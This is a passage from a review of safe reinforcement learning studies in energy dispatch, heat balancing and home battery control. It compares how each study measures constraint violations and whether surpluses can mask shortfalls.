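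The proof of the violation bound also has a gap. One step bounds each violation by the violation times the constraint's current multiplier, divided by the margin. This fails whenever the multiplier is below the margin, and the multiplier starts at zero and resets to zero after every detected switch. Even if the bound held, under a daily cycle it would grow in proportion to the number of days, so it would not show that average violation tends to zero.

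### Dispatch with net violation

*Distributed Online Economic Dispatch with Time-Varying Coupled Inequality Constraints* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2025) studies a problem closer to the utility's, in which several generators without a central controller must together produce at least as much as customers demand. Each generator keeps its own copy of the shortage price and its own estimate of the total shortage, and averages both with its neighbors' values before changing its output.

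Zhou and colleagues tested their method with five simulated generators on ten days of prices and demand from five Australian states, in 2,880 steps of five minutes. The agent received ideal forecasts one step ahead, so the test doesn't show the effect of forecast errors. They report the violation only in graphs. The average declines over the run, and the curves fluctuate when demand rises or falls sharply. Their bound on violation is at least of order T^(7/8), where T is the number of steps, or about 1,060 for this run, ignoring constants.

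Zhou and colleagues report net violation, although their model has no storage. This matters more than usual because the generators earn the market price for everything they produce. Zhou and colleagues ignore this revenue when they write that any surplus raises total cost. With the paper's cost figures and a price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the five generators together would make the most profit by producing about 6,100 megawatts, whatever the demand, if they had the capacity. If demand were 2,000 megawatts, the surplus of 4,100 megawatts in one five-minute step could cancel a shortage of 100 megawatts in each of 41 other steps.

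### Heat that has to match demand

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a site with wind and solar power, a battery, a heat store and three sources of heat. The site can buy any amount of electricity from the grid, so only heat has to balance. Every 15 minutes, heat output must match demand to within 15%.

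SafeFallback, the paper's preferred method, uses a formula to predict whether each proposed action would stay within the tolerance. If it would not, a fixed rule takes over and uses the combined heat and power plant first, then the boiler for the rest of the heat. Violation is the sum of the absolute differences between heat output and demand over a test week, divided by total demand, so surpluses and shortages both count and do not cancel out.

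| | Mismatch before training | Mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 146% | 21% |
| SafeFallback | 7.0% | 10.1% |

SafeFallback was clearly safer, but its mismatch increased with training. Producing less heat saves money, so the agent learned to use some of the tolerance.

The mismatch never exceeded 15%, which Ceusters and colleagues take as proof that the agent satisfied the constraint throughout training. But this figure is a weekly total, so a mismatch of 10% could mean that heat output was exactly right 80% of the time and off by 50% the rest. The check before each action is better evidence, though it depends on the formula's accuracy. For the heat store, the formula's typical error was about 1.4% of the store's range.

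A better formula does not necessarily reduce violations. A follow-up paper, *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023), tests a safety layer that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one the formula allows, and uses the fixed rule only when the nearest one is too far away. After training, the mismatch was 6.2%, compared with 22.3% without a safety layer. About 5% was due to the simulation, which left out the fast controllers a real site would have.

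In a second version, the agent also learned corrections to the formula from data. The formula became more accurate and the agent reduced its costs, but the mismatch rose slightly, to 6.5%. Ceusters and colleagues explain that an agent trying to reduce costs pushes the system to its limit, where it exploits any remaining error in the formula.

### A test on real equipment

Su and colleagues write that researchers rarely use real equipment as the environment for safe reinforcement learning, and do so mainly where the risks are low, as in managing a building's energy use. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, reproducing the electrical installations of four houses, each with a real battery, solar panels and a grid connection. Controllable heaters stood in for household appliances and an electric car.

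A reinforcement learning agent that learned on this equipment from the start, with the safety layer from the 2023 follow-up, exceeded the limit on the grid connection by a total of 593.9 watt-hours. A set of decision trees that Ruddick and colleagues had trained in a simulation exceeded it by 27.1 watt-hours. An electrician can interpret these figures because they are in physical units. The first is equivalent to exceeding the limit by 1 kilowatt for 36 minutes, and the second to doing so for less than two minutes.

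The reinforcement learning agent's energy costs were 25.5% higher than those of the other methods, which included simple rules and differed from each other by only 0.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning because the agent was still in training, but a household would have to pay for that period too. Ruddick and colleagues found the safety layer useful for all the methods but still prone to errors.

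### Other ways to report violations

Some studies report the largest breach instead of a total. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) requires batteries to hold enough charge for emergencies, including when part of the grid must run on its own. The largest shortfall in charge was 0.67 for an ordinary agent and practically zero (0.00000006) for one with a full safety layer. Without the safeguard for running separately from the grid, the shortfall rose to 0.40, so most of the safety came from the layer and not from what the agent had learned. Because the measure compares the batteries' combined charge with the combined minimum, extra charge in one battery can hide a shortfall in another.

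*Discrete-time linear quadratic stochastic control with equality-constrained inputs* (2026) avoids violations altogether in a simulation of home batteries. The batteries' combined consumption must equal the available solar power at every step, and the controller includes this equation in its calculation. As a result, individual batteries follow their own charging targets less closely. This approach requires the available solar power to be known when the controller acts, whereas a utility that commits its plants a day ahead has only a forecast.

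*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) trains an agent to change how the lines of a grid are connected. Voltages and currents have to stay within their limits at every step, but the paper found that enforcing this left the agent too little room to explore. The paper therefore averages the costs of violations over the run and adds a multiple of this average to the operating cost. If safe steps cost zero, they dilute a breach without cancelling it. A breach with a cost of 1 raises the average by 0.1 in a run of ten steps and by only 0.01 in a run of a hundred.

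According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), agents that learn without a model of the system usually face penalties of this kind for violations, but the penalties don't guarantee that the constraints hold at any particular step. Su and colleagues also describe totals that give less weight to later steps. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a breach 500 steps into the run counts for less than 1% of the same breach at the start. To a utility's customers, though, a power cut matters just as much if it happens later.

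The table shows what each study measured and whether good results could hide bad ones.

| Study | Task | Reported measure | Can breaches cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Capacity limits for customers and a transformer | Positive-part violation | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Matching generation to demand | Net violation | Yes, between steps |
| Ceusters and colleagues, 2022 | Matching heat to demand | Total absolute mismatch | No |
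| Ceusters and colleagues, 2023 | Matching heat to demand | Total and average absolute mismatch | No |
| Ruddick and colleagues | Home energy management | Energy above the grid limit | No |
| *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* | Emergency charge in batteries | Largest shortfall | Yes, between batteries |
| *Discrete-time linear quadratic stochastic control with equality-constrained inputs* | Matching battery charging to solar power | Match at every step | No |
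| *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* | Reconnecting power lines | Average violation cost | Not if safe steps cost zero |
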